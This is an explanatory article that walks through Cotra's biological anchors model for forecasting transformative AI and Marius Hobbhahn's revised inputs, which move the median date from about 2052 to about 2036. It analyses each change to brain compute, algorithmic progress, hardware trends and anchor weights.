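# Marius Hobbhahn's shorter-timelines version of the biological anchors AI forecast

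## Cotra's biological anchors model and its 2020 forecast

The biological anchors model forecasts when it will become affordable to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra built it in 2020 as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Brains are the only working example of general intelligence, so she used facts about brains and their evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to produce general intelligence. Her median date was 2052. On 16 November 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher now at Apollo Research, published a version that kept the model's structure but changed its inputs, which moved the date to about 2036.

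Cotra shared the draft on the forum LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". The report still became a standard reference. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found it the most informative forecast of transformative AI, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

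Cotra treats computation as the scarce input to AI development. Many of the techniques behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual summary of the model by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Computation is also easy to count in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a brain or a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

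The model compares two quantities for each year from 2025 to 2100:

- computation needed = FLOP to train TAI with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain from better algorithms since
- computation affordable = dollars a developer will spend on one training run × FLOP per dollar

The model estimates the probability that the affordable amount of training compute has overtaken the amount needed for transformative AI (TAI). It leaves out the time needed to gather data, run the training and put the result to work, so the 2052 median is for when training becomes affordable, and TAI itself could come later.

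### From brain speed to training cost

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) drew on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith to estimate the human brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. With values near the middle of these ranges, the estimate allows several operations per signal.

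Cotra assumed that a TAI model would need about ten times as much computation as the human brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second (three or four words, when reading). The factor of ten is a judgement about how the neural networks of 2020 compare with brains. Some of the support for it comes from a brief survey by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, who found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts.

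Running speed then gives model size. A neural network stores what it learns in parameters, adjustable numbers that play roughly the part of synapses, and within a given design each parameter does a fairly constant amount of arithmetic. Cotra divided by about 30 and got 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Size in turn determines how much training data the model needs:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants fitted to existing systems. K × P^α is the number of data points. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change improved a system's performance. Cotra set α at about 0.8. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs about six times the data, and since it also takes ten times the computation to run, training takes about 60 times the computation. A tenfold error in the brain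 estimate thus becomes a roughly 60-fold error in the estimate of training computation.

Cotra gave the example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, in about an hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and gave it 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, training it would take around 65 billion data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost $200 million at the prices she assumed, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

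Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Long horizons might be necessary because people learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do. Cotra thought TAI would probably need that ability, and that engineers were unlikely to write it by hand. It would have to come from training, as it came from evolution in humans, where feedback arrived once per generation. Shorter horizons might be enough because a person can often judge a single step of a long task without waiting for the outcome, and a model might chain short pieces of reasoning into long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to win 20-minute matches with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

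### The six anchors

Cotra used six hypotheses, called anchors, each with its own wide probability distribution over training compute. She weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training cost, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-based model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
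| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-based model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-based model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The evolution anchor has the simplest arithmetic. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was similar to a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she estimated at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment. The total is therefore 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP. Although each worm computes little, the nematodes' combined 10²⁵ FLOP/s is slightly more than the 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s of seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

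Cotra thought engineers could do better than evolution, since nature did not choose its population sizes to save computation and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She left the median at 10⁴¹ partly as a rough adjustment for things the calculation omits. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses one possible omission, the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Cotra believed that the model's own computation would probably be larger, but she was not confident, so 10⁴¹ is unreliable as an upper bound.

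The lifetime anchor, at the low end, starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, to 10²⁷, because machines learn much less from the same experience. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on something like a hundred human lifetimes of reading. She then reduced the probability on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and around $1 million, and if that much, or even a few hundred times that much, were enough for transformative AI (TAI), somebody would presumably have noticed. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

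The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains, so the hard part of training may involve only 750 million parameters. Cotra was sceptical of this anchor too, because the same reasoning implied that a mouse-sized model that learns new video games should have cost a little over $2 million, and no such model existed.

Cotra set her weights cumulatively. She put 90% on the evolution anchor's compute estimate or less being enough, and 80% on the long-horizon anchor's estimate or less. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors got 35% between them. The medium-horizon anchor, her favourite, got 30%, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor. She acknowledged that these weights were subjective and expected other people's to differ.

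The weights sum to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training TAI with 2020 methods would take more computation than the evolution anchor implies. Cotra had no way to say how much more, so in that case she assumed no TAI for the rest of the century, a choice she called somewhat conservative. She thought someone could defend giving this possibility 25%, but not 50%.

### Better algorithms, cheaper hardware, bigger budgets

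Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the landmark network of 2012. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the computation needed had halved every 16 months.

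Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI than for image classification, which has a clear benchmark that large groups of researchers can work on directly. Nobody can work on TAI that way because nobody has built it, and progress may also have to come separately in vision, language and motor control. She chose a halving time of 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, 3 years for the short-horizon and genome anchors and 2 years for the rest, and capped the total gain at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold. Over a decade, halving every 16 months cuts the compute required about 180-fold, compared with 32-fold for halving every two years and sevenfold for halving every 3.5 years.

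Cotra wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes this passage and attributes most of the forecast's error to her estimate of that input. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment to the halving time and that some readers would want to adjust it down instead of up. She had put most of her effort into estimating the compute needed for training in 2020, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she also spent less time on her figures for hardware prices and spending.

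Cotra assumed that one dollar of hardware would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this price-performance would double every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and the budget to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based this ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

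If each ceiling is treated as a hard stop, one can calculate by hand when an anchor's training run becomes affordable. With 2020 algorithms, the medium-horizon anchor has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. By about 2045, better algorithms have cut that a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹. A dollar then buys roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1% of US GDP, assuming GDP grows 3% a year, is about $440 billion. That budget buys a little over 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the run has just become affordable. The same calculation puts the median short-horizon run in the late 2030s and the median long-horizon run in the early 2060s.

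### The dates, and Cotra's revision in 2022

Combining the weighted anchors, the model gives a 10% chance that training TAI is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra usually rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 2100 figure is well below 100% because of the 10% she had set aside and because the highest compute requirements in the distributions remain unaffordable even then. She also published two alternative sets of inputs, an aggressive one that gives a median of about 2040 and a conservative one that gives about 2090.

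According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model overstated the chances of TAI in the early years, when regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could delay it even if funding was available. She thought the model understated the chances in later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to reach TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

In August 2022 Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She presented these as her overall views rather than a new run of the model. Her main reason for the change was a lower bar for what would count as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce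 the rest. That task looked easier and learnable on short horizons, because code gives quick feedback and a system that accelerates AI research need not learn wholly new skills as efficiently as a person. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly brain size would be enough.

Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which equals about eight years of hardware progress at the rate she had assumed. She now expected profits from early AI products to bring more money into research than her trend lines allowed for. Deep learning had kept improving for two more years, and AI systems had beaten some benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted.

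Other evidence favored longer timelines. Commercial use of language models had disappointed Cotra, and the 2022 Chinchilla study showed that data needs grow in proportion to model size (an exponent of 1), whereas she had used an exponent of 0.8. Training a model of a given size would therefore take more data and more compute.

Commenters found it strange that the new numbers imply an almost 4% chance of TAI per year in the late 2030s but only 1% per year through the 2040s. Cotra granted that the figures might shift if she thought about them longer, but she defended the general shape. She argued that spending was growing quickly from a low base, and that if this growth did not lead to TAI, budgets would eventually become too large to keep growing at that pace.

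## The inputs Hobbhahn changed, and his reasons

Hobbhahn wrote his version of the model for a prize. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had offered money for essays that would change its views on AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the prize lapsed. Hobbhahn posted the essay anyway on 16 November, as *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*.

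Hobbhahn wrote that he collected his disagreements with Cotra's report and put them into the model before he saw that they moved the dates earlier, and that he would have argued for later dates if the model had produced them. He also tried to change as few inputs as possible. The reasons below come from his post, which gives each one in a few sentences and leaves the detail to a longer document.

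| Input | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| TAI's computation relative to the brain | 10 times (+1 order of magnitude) | 0.3 times (−0.5) |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Hardware price-performance doubling time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% |
| Weight on short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
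| Weight on medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 35% |
| Weight on long-horizon anchor | 15% | 17% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |

Each column of weights adds up to 90%, so Hobbhahn kept the 10% that Cotra set aside in case all six anchors are too low.

### A model smaller than a brain

Hobbhahn kept the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Cotra had assumed that TAI would need ten times that to run, but Hobbhahn assumed about a third of it. This lowers the requirement from 10¹⁶ to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second, a 32-fold cut. In Cotra's formula a smaller model also needs less data, so training takes about 500 times less compute. The median for the medium-horizon anchor falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 6 × 10³¹.

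Cotra's factor of ten combined two guesses, as she explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. A transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which might save one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which leaves a net penalty of one order of magnitude. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, resolve more detail and take less energy to make. Solar panels are an exception because they convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, though they are far more expensive to produce. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions one of Cotra's comparisons between AI systems and animals, in which she judged that DeepMind's StarCraft player used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive, and asks what the two were supposed to be impressive at.

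Hobbhahn argued that the brain is a poor guide to the size a machine needs, because people learn under constraints that machines don't have. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so a bigger brain helps an animal that has only one lifetime of experience to learn from, while a machine with plenty of data could manage with a smaller network. People also have to learn from their experiences in sequence, whereas a network can process many examples at once. Cotra gave Filan the example of a model that trains on 100 million data points in 1,000 steps of 100,000 each. Parallel training takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it supports Hobbhahn's argument mainly by making enormous datasets practical.

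Hobbhahn's argument is at least consistent with the rest of the forecast, even though the formula gives a smaller model less data rather than more. The amounts are so large that the reduction hardly matters. With a horizon of one second, Cotra's brain-based model would train on about 6 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds and Hobbhahn's on about 4 × 10¹³. A 32-year-old has lived through 10⁹ seconds, so Hobbhahn's smaller model would still get some 40,000 times as much experience.

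A harder objection is that if extra size lets people learn from so little data, a smaller model may lack that ability. In 2020, Cotra thought TAI would probably need it. Hobbhahn's lower figure is easier to defend if TAI can learn most of its skills during training. Cotra had moved towards that view by August 2022, when she decided that automating AI research might be enough.

The brain's other handicap, according to Hobbhahn, is limited energy, since it has to run on what its owner can eat and a data centre does not. He conceded that evolution may have responded to scarce energy by making brains very efficient, which would leave a machine little waste to remove. Christiano's survey, in which machines usually needed more energy than their natural counterparts, fits that possibility better. The survey doesn't settle the matter, though, because an energy-efficient brain could still need many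 operations.

The published summary has no calculation that leads to −0.5 rather than 0 or −1, and a difference of half an order of magnitude changes the training compute about eightfold. The brain estimate that it adjusts is no more certain. Carlsmith's estimate, in Coefficient Giving's *Brain computation report*, is a best-guess median for one particular type of brain model, and he noted that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. Hobbhahn's whole change falls well within Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

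### Faster algorithmic progress

Over a decade, Hobbhahn's halving times cut the computation needed between about 75-fold and 200-fold, compared with sevenfold to 32-fold at Cotra's rates.

The fast end of Hobbhahn's range of halving times, about 16 to 19 months, almost exactly matches the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. Cotra had assumed slower progress than they measured because nobody can work on TAI directly, and Hobbhahn in effect removed most of that adjustment. Other figures that Cotra cited are compatible with his range. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she noted that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems halved its solving time about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, on fixed hardware. Christiano thought an older study of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hobbhahn's range is towards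 the fast end of that, and Cotra's extends beyond the slow end.

Hobbhahn's main reason was that transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and most other language models, seemed to be improving faster than vision models. He also thought the usual way of measuring progress missed important components. The language evidence partly addresses Cotra's worry, because a language model is a closer stand-in for TAI than a program that labels photographs. But a technique that improves text prediction might not help with everything else TAI has to do. Later measurements have supported the faster rate.

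He also thought Cotra had left out what he called "software for hardware". The term covered AI accelerators, such as Google's TPU chips, and the software they make possible, as well as compilers, the programming framework PyTorch and libraries like DeepSpeed. Hernandez and Brown's method does miss such gains, because it counts the operations needed to reach a given score, and a better compiler makes each operation cheaper or faster without changing that count.

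Cotra's model already included some of this under hardware, however. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which Hobbhahn wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, her projection of hardware prices allowed for chip specialisation as well as smaller transistors. Accelerators are specialised chips, so including them in algorithmic progress too would count them twice. Compilers and libraries are more likely to be something she missed, but their gains are limited. They mostly raise the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses, which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts at between 20% and 70%. A developer who starts at 20% can get at most a one-time fivefold speedup this way.

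The overlap probably has little effect on Hobbhahn's number, since the image-classifier study supports 1.3 years even without accelerators. It would matter more to someone who used this argument to justify a figure shorter than 1.3 years.

His remaining reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He mentioned AI that finds faster ways to multiply matrices (the grids of numbers that neural networks work on), automated prompt writing and narrow systems that assist researchers. This is a reason to expect the halving time to keep shrinking, but his model holds it fixed. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model handles this more naturally because it includes a separate term for AI's contribution to research.

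A faster rate also makes Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress more important. At Hobbhahn's halving times, progress reaches a hundredfold limit in 9 to 11 years and a hundred-thousandfold limit in 22 to 27. If her limits stay the same, some of the extra speed only makes progress stop sooner.

### Less weight on evolution and the genome

Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, chiefly because gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, searches much more efficiently than evolution. Evolution makes random changes to genomes and keeps those that leave more descendants, so an animal's whole life provides only one noisy measure of its entire genome. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, using only a few times as much computation as running the network. Hobbhahn added that AI systems can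 start from human knowledge and skip much of what evolution had to discover. For example, a model trained on text can learn language and arithmetic from what people have written.

Gradient descent needs a network design and a measurable error to start with, and evolution had no engineer to supply either. If the hard part of building TAI is finding the brain's learning procedure, rather than setting parameters once that procedure is known, gradient descent's efficiency gain over evolution could be smaller than the comparison suggests. But it would have to be far smaller before 10⁴¹ FLOP looked like a sensible central estimate.

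Cotra's model already includes this argument in its genome anchor. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, that anchor differs from the evolution anchor by assuming that gradients can search the space of designs far more efficiently than evolution did. To the nearest power of ten, the median is 10³³ FLOP for the genome anchor and 10⁴¹ FLOP for the evolution anchor. Someone convinced by the gradient argument might therefore move weight from the evolution anchor to the genome anchor. Hobbhahn instead cut the genome anchor's weight even more sharply, from 10% to 1%, which requires a separate explanation.

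His reason was that turning bytes of genome into parameters of a network is implausible. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, and four letters fit into a byte, which gives 750 million bytes and, on this anchor, 750 million parameters. But a parameter sets the strength of a connection, while a stretch of DNA may code for a protein in the kidney. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours. The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections one by one, since the brain has more than 100,000 synapses for every byte of genome.

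The case for the anchor is that engineers, like evolution, might search for a compact recipe for a brain. The resulting machine would be very unusual. It would do 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second with 750 million parameters, or some 13 million operations per parameter, compared with about 30 in an ordinary network. Cotra told Filan that "we don't make models like that" and that the nearest attempts she had found didn't seem to have worked well. She had already given the anchor less weight for this reason. Hobbhahn shared her doubt and treated it as more serious.

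These cuts freed 16 percentage points. Nine went to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and seven to the medium and long horizons. The effect is smaller than it looks in the table, because the genome anchor was one of those that required less compute. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight in both Cotra's version and Hobbhahn's. Similarly, when Cotra gave all six anchors equal weight, the chance of TAI within 30 years hardly moved, though the chance within five or ten years changed a good deal. So the new weights matter mainly for very early dates, where most of the effect comes from the lifetime anchor.

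### Could nearly current computation be enough?

Hobbhahn raised the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to 10%. Cotra had kept it low because she saw little time left for machines to start learning as quickly as people do. She had also lowered the probability that the cheapest amounts of computation would be enough for TAI. She told Filan that if TAI cost $1 million, somebody would almost certainly have built it already, while at $30 billion she was indifferent about whether it would already have happened.

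Hobbhahn called this adjustment too radical. He thought a model like "GPT-5 or Gato 3" could be transformative, though he did not consider this the most likely outcome. OpenAI's latest numbered release at the time was GPT-3, and Gato was a DeepMind system from earlier in 2022 that used one network to play games, caption images and control a robot arm. He gave the name "transformer TAI hypothesis" to the idea that one more order of magnitude of scale, plus some engineering, would be enough for transformative AI.

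The disagreement is about training runs roughly ten times as large as that of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run would take about 250 times as much computation as AlphaStar, which is in the range Cotra had discounted. By November 2022 no company had published a run that large, so outsiders could not point to a failed attempt. Cotra's argument depends on investors recognising a bargain before anyone has shown that it works. That assumption is reasonable when a run costs $1 million, which many groups could spend on a gamble, but weaker when it costs hundreds of millions.

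None of this makes success at that scale likely. PaLM was not transformative, and the lifetime anchor's median, 10²⁸ FLOP, is 4,000 times PaLM's training computation. A weight of 10% seems fair for an outcome that a forecaster does not consider absurd but would not choose as a median estimate.

Hobbhahn also acknowledged relying partly on intuition. AI was progressing faster than he had expected, and people who worked on it full time tended to expect TAI sooner. Both made him less sceptical of very early dates. The unexpectedly fast progress is evidence for shorter timelines, but the opinions of full-time researchers are harder to use as evidence, because people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to choose that career.

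### Slower hardware, and why he withdrew the argument

Only one of Hobbhahn's listed disagreements with Cotra made the forecast dates later. He thought she was too optimistic about hardware, so he lengthened the doubling time of price-performance from 2.5 to 2.8 years. With that change, a dollar buys 12 times as much computation after a decade, instead of 16 times.

The view came from his own research on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. For Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, he and Besiroglu collected data on 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, very close to Cotra's 2.5. The doubling time was shorter for GPUs used in machine learning, at 2.07 years, and longer for the best GPU of each month, at 2.95 years. Past trends therefore gave little reason to change Cotra's figure, but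 the two of them expected a slowdown. In *Predicting GPU Performance*, they argued that transistors could not shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, and forecast that GPUs of the current kind would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

In December 2023 Hobbhahn added a note to the post saying that he was probably wrong about this. The problem was that both studies measured performance at 32-bit precision (FP32), in which the chip uses 32 binary digits for each number. Neural networks can use shorter, much less precise numbers, which take up less memory and less of the chip. The forecast had also excluded tensor cores, circuits in newer chips made specifically for multiplying matrices. Looking back on *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Hobbhahn wrote that FP32 was "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML" and that he and Besiroglu had known this when they wrote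 it.

Hobbhahn changed his mind after a follow-up, Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study, which covered 47 chips used in machine learning. Their speed with 32-bit numbers (FP32) had doubled every 2.3 years. But the chips ran about eight times faster on average with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores than in FP32, a gain that would have taken about seven years at the FP32 rate. With 8-bit integers, they ran about 13 times faster than in FP32. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that period, ran 15 times faster with 16-bit tensor cores. That brought it to almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the top of the range in which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had expected progress to end.

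Hobbhahn concluded that hardware for machine learning was improving faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capability every two years. That seems right for the years in which chipmakers were introducing shorter number formats. It is less clear that it should change a forecast for the 2030s, because the switch is largely a one-time gain, and chips that have gone from 32 bits to 4 have very few left to remove. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the trend looks much like the old one. Epoch AI's *Peak performance hardware on different precisions*, which covers chips up to 2025, finds that speed doubles every 2.3 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises estimates that mix 16-bit and 4-bit results, which show nearly double the paper's own rate of progress, and calls it implausible that such gains could continue.

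Slow progress in memory is another reason for caution. Epoch AI found that memory capacity and read speed had each doubled only about every four years, so processors increasingly sit idle until data arrives. Given this evidence, a better correction would have been to return to a doubling time near Cotra's 2.5 years and add a one-off gain for the new number formats. Adding that gain would also mean removing accelerators from "software for hardware", to avoid counting the same chips twice.

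### What he left unmodelled

Hobbhahn listed several things his inputs left out, including regulation, international conflict, pandemics and financial crises. He expected all of them to push the dates back a bit, but thought AI was already too powerful for such disruptions to stop its progress. A temporary disruption could still matter, because Cotra's model has the largest training budget doubling every two years. If a financial crisis froze that budget for four years, it would be a quarter of the size the model assumes.

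He also thought the model was overconfident because it uses single fixed values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time.

An error in horizon length could add more to the compute estimate than any other item on the list. Hobbhahn was not sure that the concept captured what matters, but he kept it because he had no better alternative. Part of the difficulty is that a horizon depends on how engineers set up the training as well as on the task. Cotra gave Filan the example of a model that has to make coffee. It could get feedback only once the cup is full, or after each correct step, which would shorten the horizon without changing the task. She also noted that horizons had grown from about seven seconds in the Atari games of 2015 to five or ten minutes in Dota and StarCraft by 2020. In her formula, training compute rises in proportion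 to the horizon, and the medium-horizon anchor covers horizons a thousand times longer than the short-horizon anchor. Hobbhahn's smaller model reduces compute by a factor of 500, so underestimating the horizon by a factor of a thousand would cancel that reduction.

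## The dates his versions give

Hobbhahn ran three sets of inputs through Cotra's model. Besides his best guess, he published an aggressive version and an "independent impression", which he adjusted by hand for matters outside the model. Hobbhahn gives the year by which each version reaches a 10%, 50% and 75% chance that training TAI is affordable:

| Version | 10% | 50% (median) | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
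| Aggressive | before 2025 | about 2032 | about 2038 |
| Best guess | about 2025 | about 2036 | about 2052 |
| Independent impression | about 2028 | about 2041 | about 2058 |
| Cotra (2020) | about 2032 | about 2052 | about 2085 |

(For Cotra's 10% date, Epoch AI has 2031.)

The aggressive version differs from the best guess in nearly every input. It assumes that TAI needs a tenth of the brain's computation instead of a third, which reduces the training computation by a further factor of about eight. The computation needed halves every 1 to 1.3 years instead of every 1.3 to 1.6, and hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, Cotra's figure, instead of every 2.8. The lifetime anchor's weight rises from 10% to 16% and the short-horizon anchor's from 24% to 40%, while the medium-horizon anchor's falls from 35% to 20% and the long-horizon anchor's from 17% to 10%.

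These weights help explain why the aggressive version goes from 50% to 75% in six years, while the best guess takes 16. In the aggressive version, the lifetime, genome, short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors together have 77% of the weight, so the model can reach 75% with almost no contribution from the long-horizon anchor. In the best guess they have 70%, so the last few percentage points have to come mostly from long-horizon training runs, which need thousands of times more computation than medium-horizon ones.

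### How far each change moves the date

Hobbhahn's post gives results only for complete sets of inputs, so it doesn't show how much of the 16-year change in the median comes from each input. The simple calculations below give a rough idea, but they are not output from Cotra's model or Hobbhahn's version of it.

Suppose that the training budget never grows and that TAI needs 10 orders of magnitude more computation than the budget buys. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware then have to close the whole gap:

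years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ (0.301 ÷ algorithmic halving time + 0.301 ÷ hardware doubling time)

The 0.301 is the logarithm of 2, the fraction of an order of magnitude that one doubling covers. With a halving time of 2.75 years, the middle of Cotra's range, and her hardware doubling time of 2.5 years, the gap narrows by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year and closes in about 44 years. With Hobbhahn's halving time of 1.45 years and doubling time of 2.8 years, it closes in about 32 years. His smaller model also narrows the gap by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which reduces the time to about 27 years.

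The real forecasting model gives different dates, partly because it lets spending grow. A budget that doubles every two years narrows the compute gap by another 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, until it reaches Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP in about 2042. A smaller AI model also needs less training data, so Hobbhahn's change to model size cuts the required training compute by 2.7 orders of magnitude (500-fold) rather than 1.5.

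The table below includes both effects and applies Hobbhahn's changes to the median medium-horizon run. It counts progress from 2025 and assumes that spending stops growing and algorithms stop improving once they reach Cotra's limits.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Hardware doubling time of 2.8 years | 2046 |
| Algorithmic halving time of 1.45 years | 2044 |
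| The same, with no limit on algorithmic progress | 2041 |
| Smaller model | 2037 |
| Slower hardware, faster algorithms and smaller model | 2036 |

In the last row, the smaller model initially requires 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. By 2036, better algorithms have cut that about 200-fold, to 3 × 10²⁹. A dollar then buys about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a budget of $47 billion is just enough. The exact match with Hobbhahn's median is partly luck, because this is one point on one anchor. With Cotra's own inputs, the same method gives a date eight years earlier than her median.

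The smaller model accounts for most of the change. Faster algorithms make almost no difference by themselves, because Cotra limited the gain for this anchor to a thousandfold, and her slower rate reaches that limit by about 2045 anyway. The effect of the algorithmic halving time therefore depends on this limit, which Hobbhahn's summary doesn't discuss. In the simpler calculation, which has no limit and no growth in spending, faster algorithms alone bring the date forward by 13 years.

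Hobbhahn also attributed most of the shift to earlier dates to the lower computation requirement. He wrote that anyone who accepts it should put most of the probability between 2025 and 2035, whereas Cotra's model would suggest 2035 to 2045. His own best guess puts about 40% between 2025 and 2036, which is less than "most" but still a lot for one decade.

The same arithmetic suggests why his changes move the late dates much more than the early ones. Going from Cotra's version to his best guess moves the 10% date by seven years, the median by 16 and the 75% date by 33. While budgets are still growing quickly, Cotra's medium-horizon gap closes by about 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, so a saving of 2.7 orders of magnitude brings the date forward by a little over six years. Once spending and algorithms have both reached their limits, only cheaper hardware and economic growth still narrow the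 gap. It then closes by 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, and the same saving brings the date forward by 20 years. Hobbhahn's lower weight on the evolution anchor probably adds to the change in the late dates, since that anchor's median training run stays out of reach for most of the century.

### What the years refer to

As in Cotra's version, the dates are for when training a transformative system would become affordable. Hobbhahn guessed that engineering the system, training it and seeing a transformative effect on the economy would take another zero to four years, which puts his best-guess median for that effect between 2036 and 2040.

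The aggressive version gives about a 15% chance that training TAI would be possible before 2025. Hobbhahn stressed that this was not the chance that anyone would have done it. The model's first year is 2025, so the 15% presumably covers all the training runs already affordable that year. At Cotra's prices, the $1 billion budget for 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The median short-horizon run on the aggressive inputs needs about 2.5 × 10²⁷, or about six times as much, but the estimates for that anchor range over several orders of magnitude, and the lowest fit within the budget. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have 56% of the weight, so the model reaches 15% if a little over a quarter of that weight is on runs affordable in 2025.

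Hobbhahn connected this early probability with his "transformer TAI hypothesis", but the connection is loose. Under the hypothesis, TAI needs only one more order of magnitude of scale, whereas a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 160 times as much compute as PaLM's training run. The 15% therefore includes cases in which TAI needs two more orders of magnitude, so someone could reject the hypothesis as Hobbhahn stated it and still accept much of the 15%.

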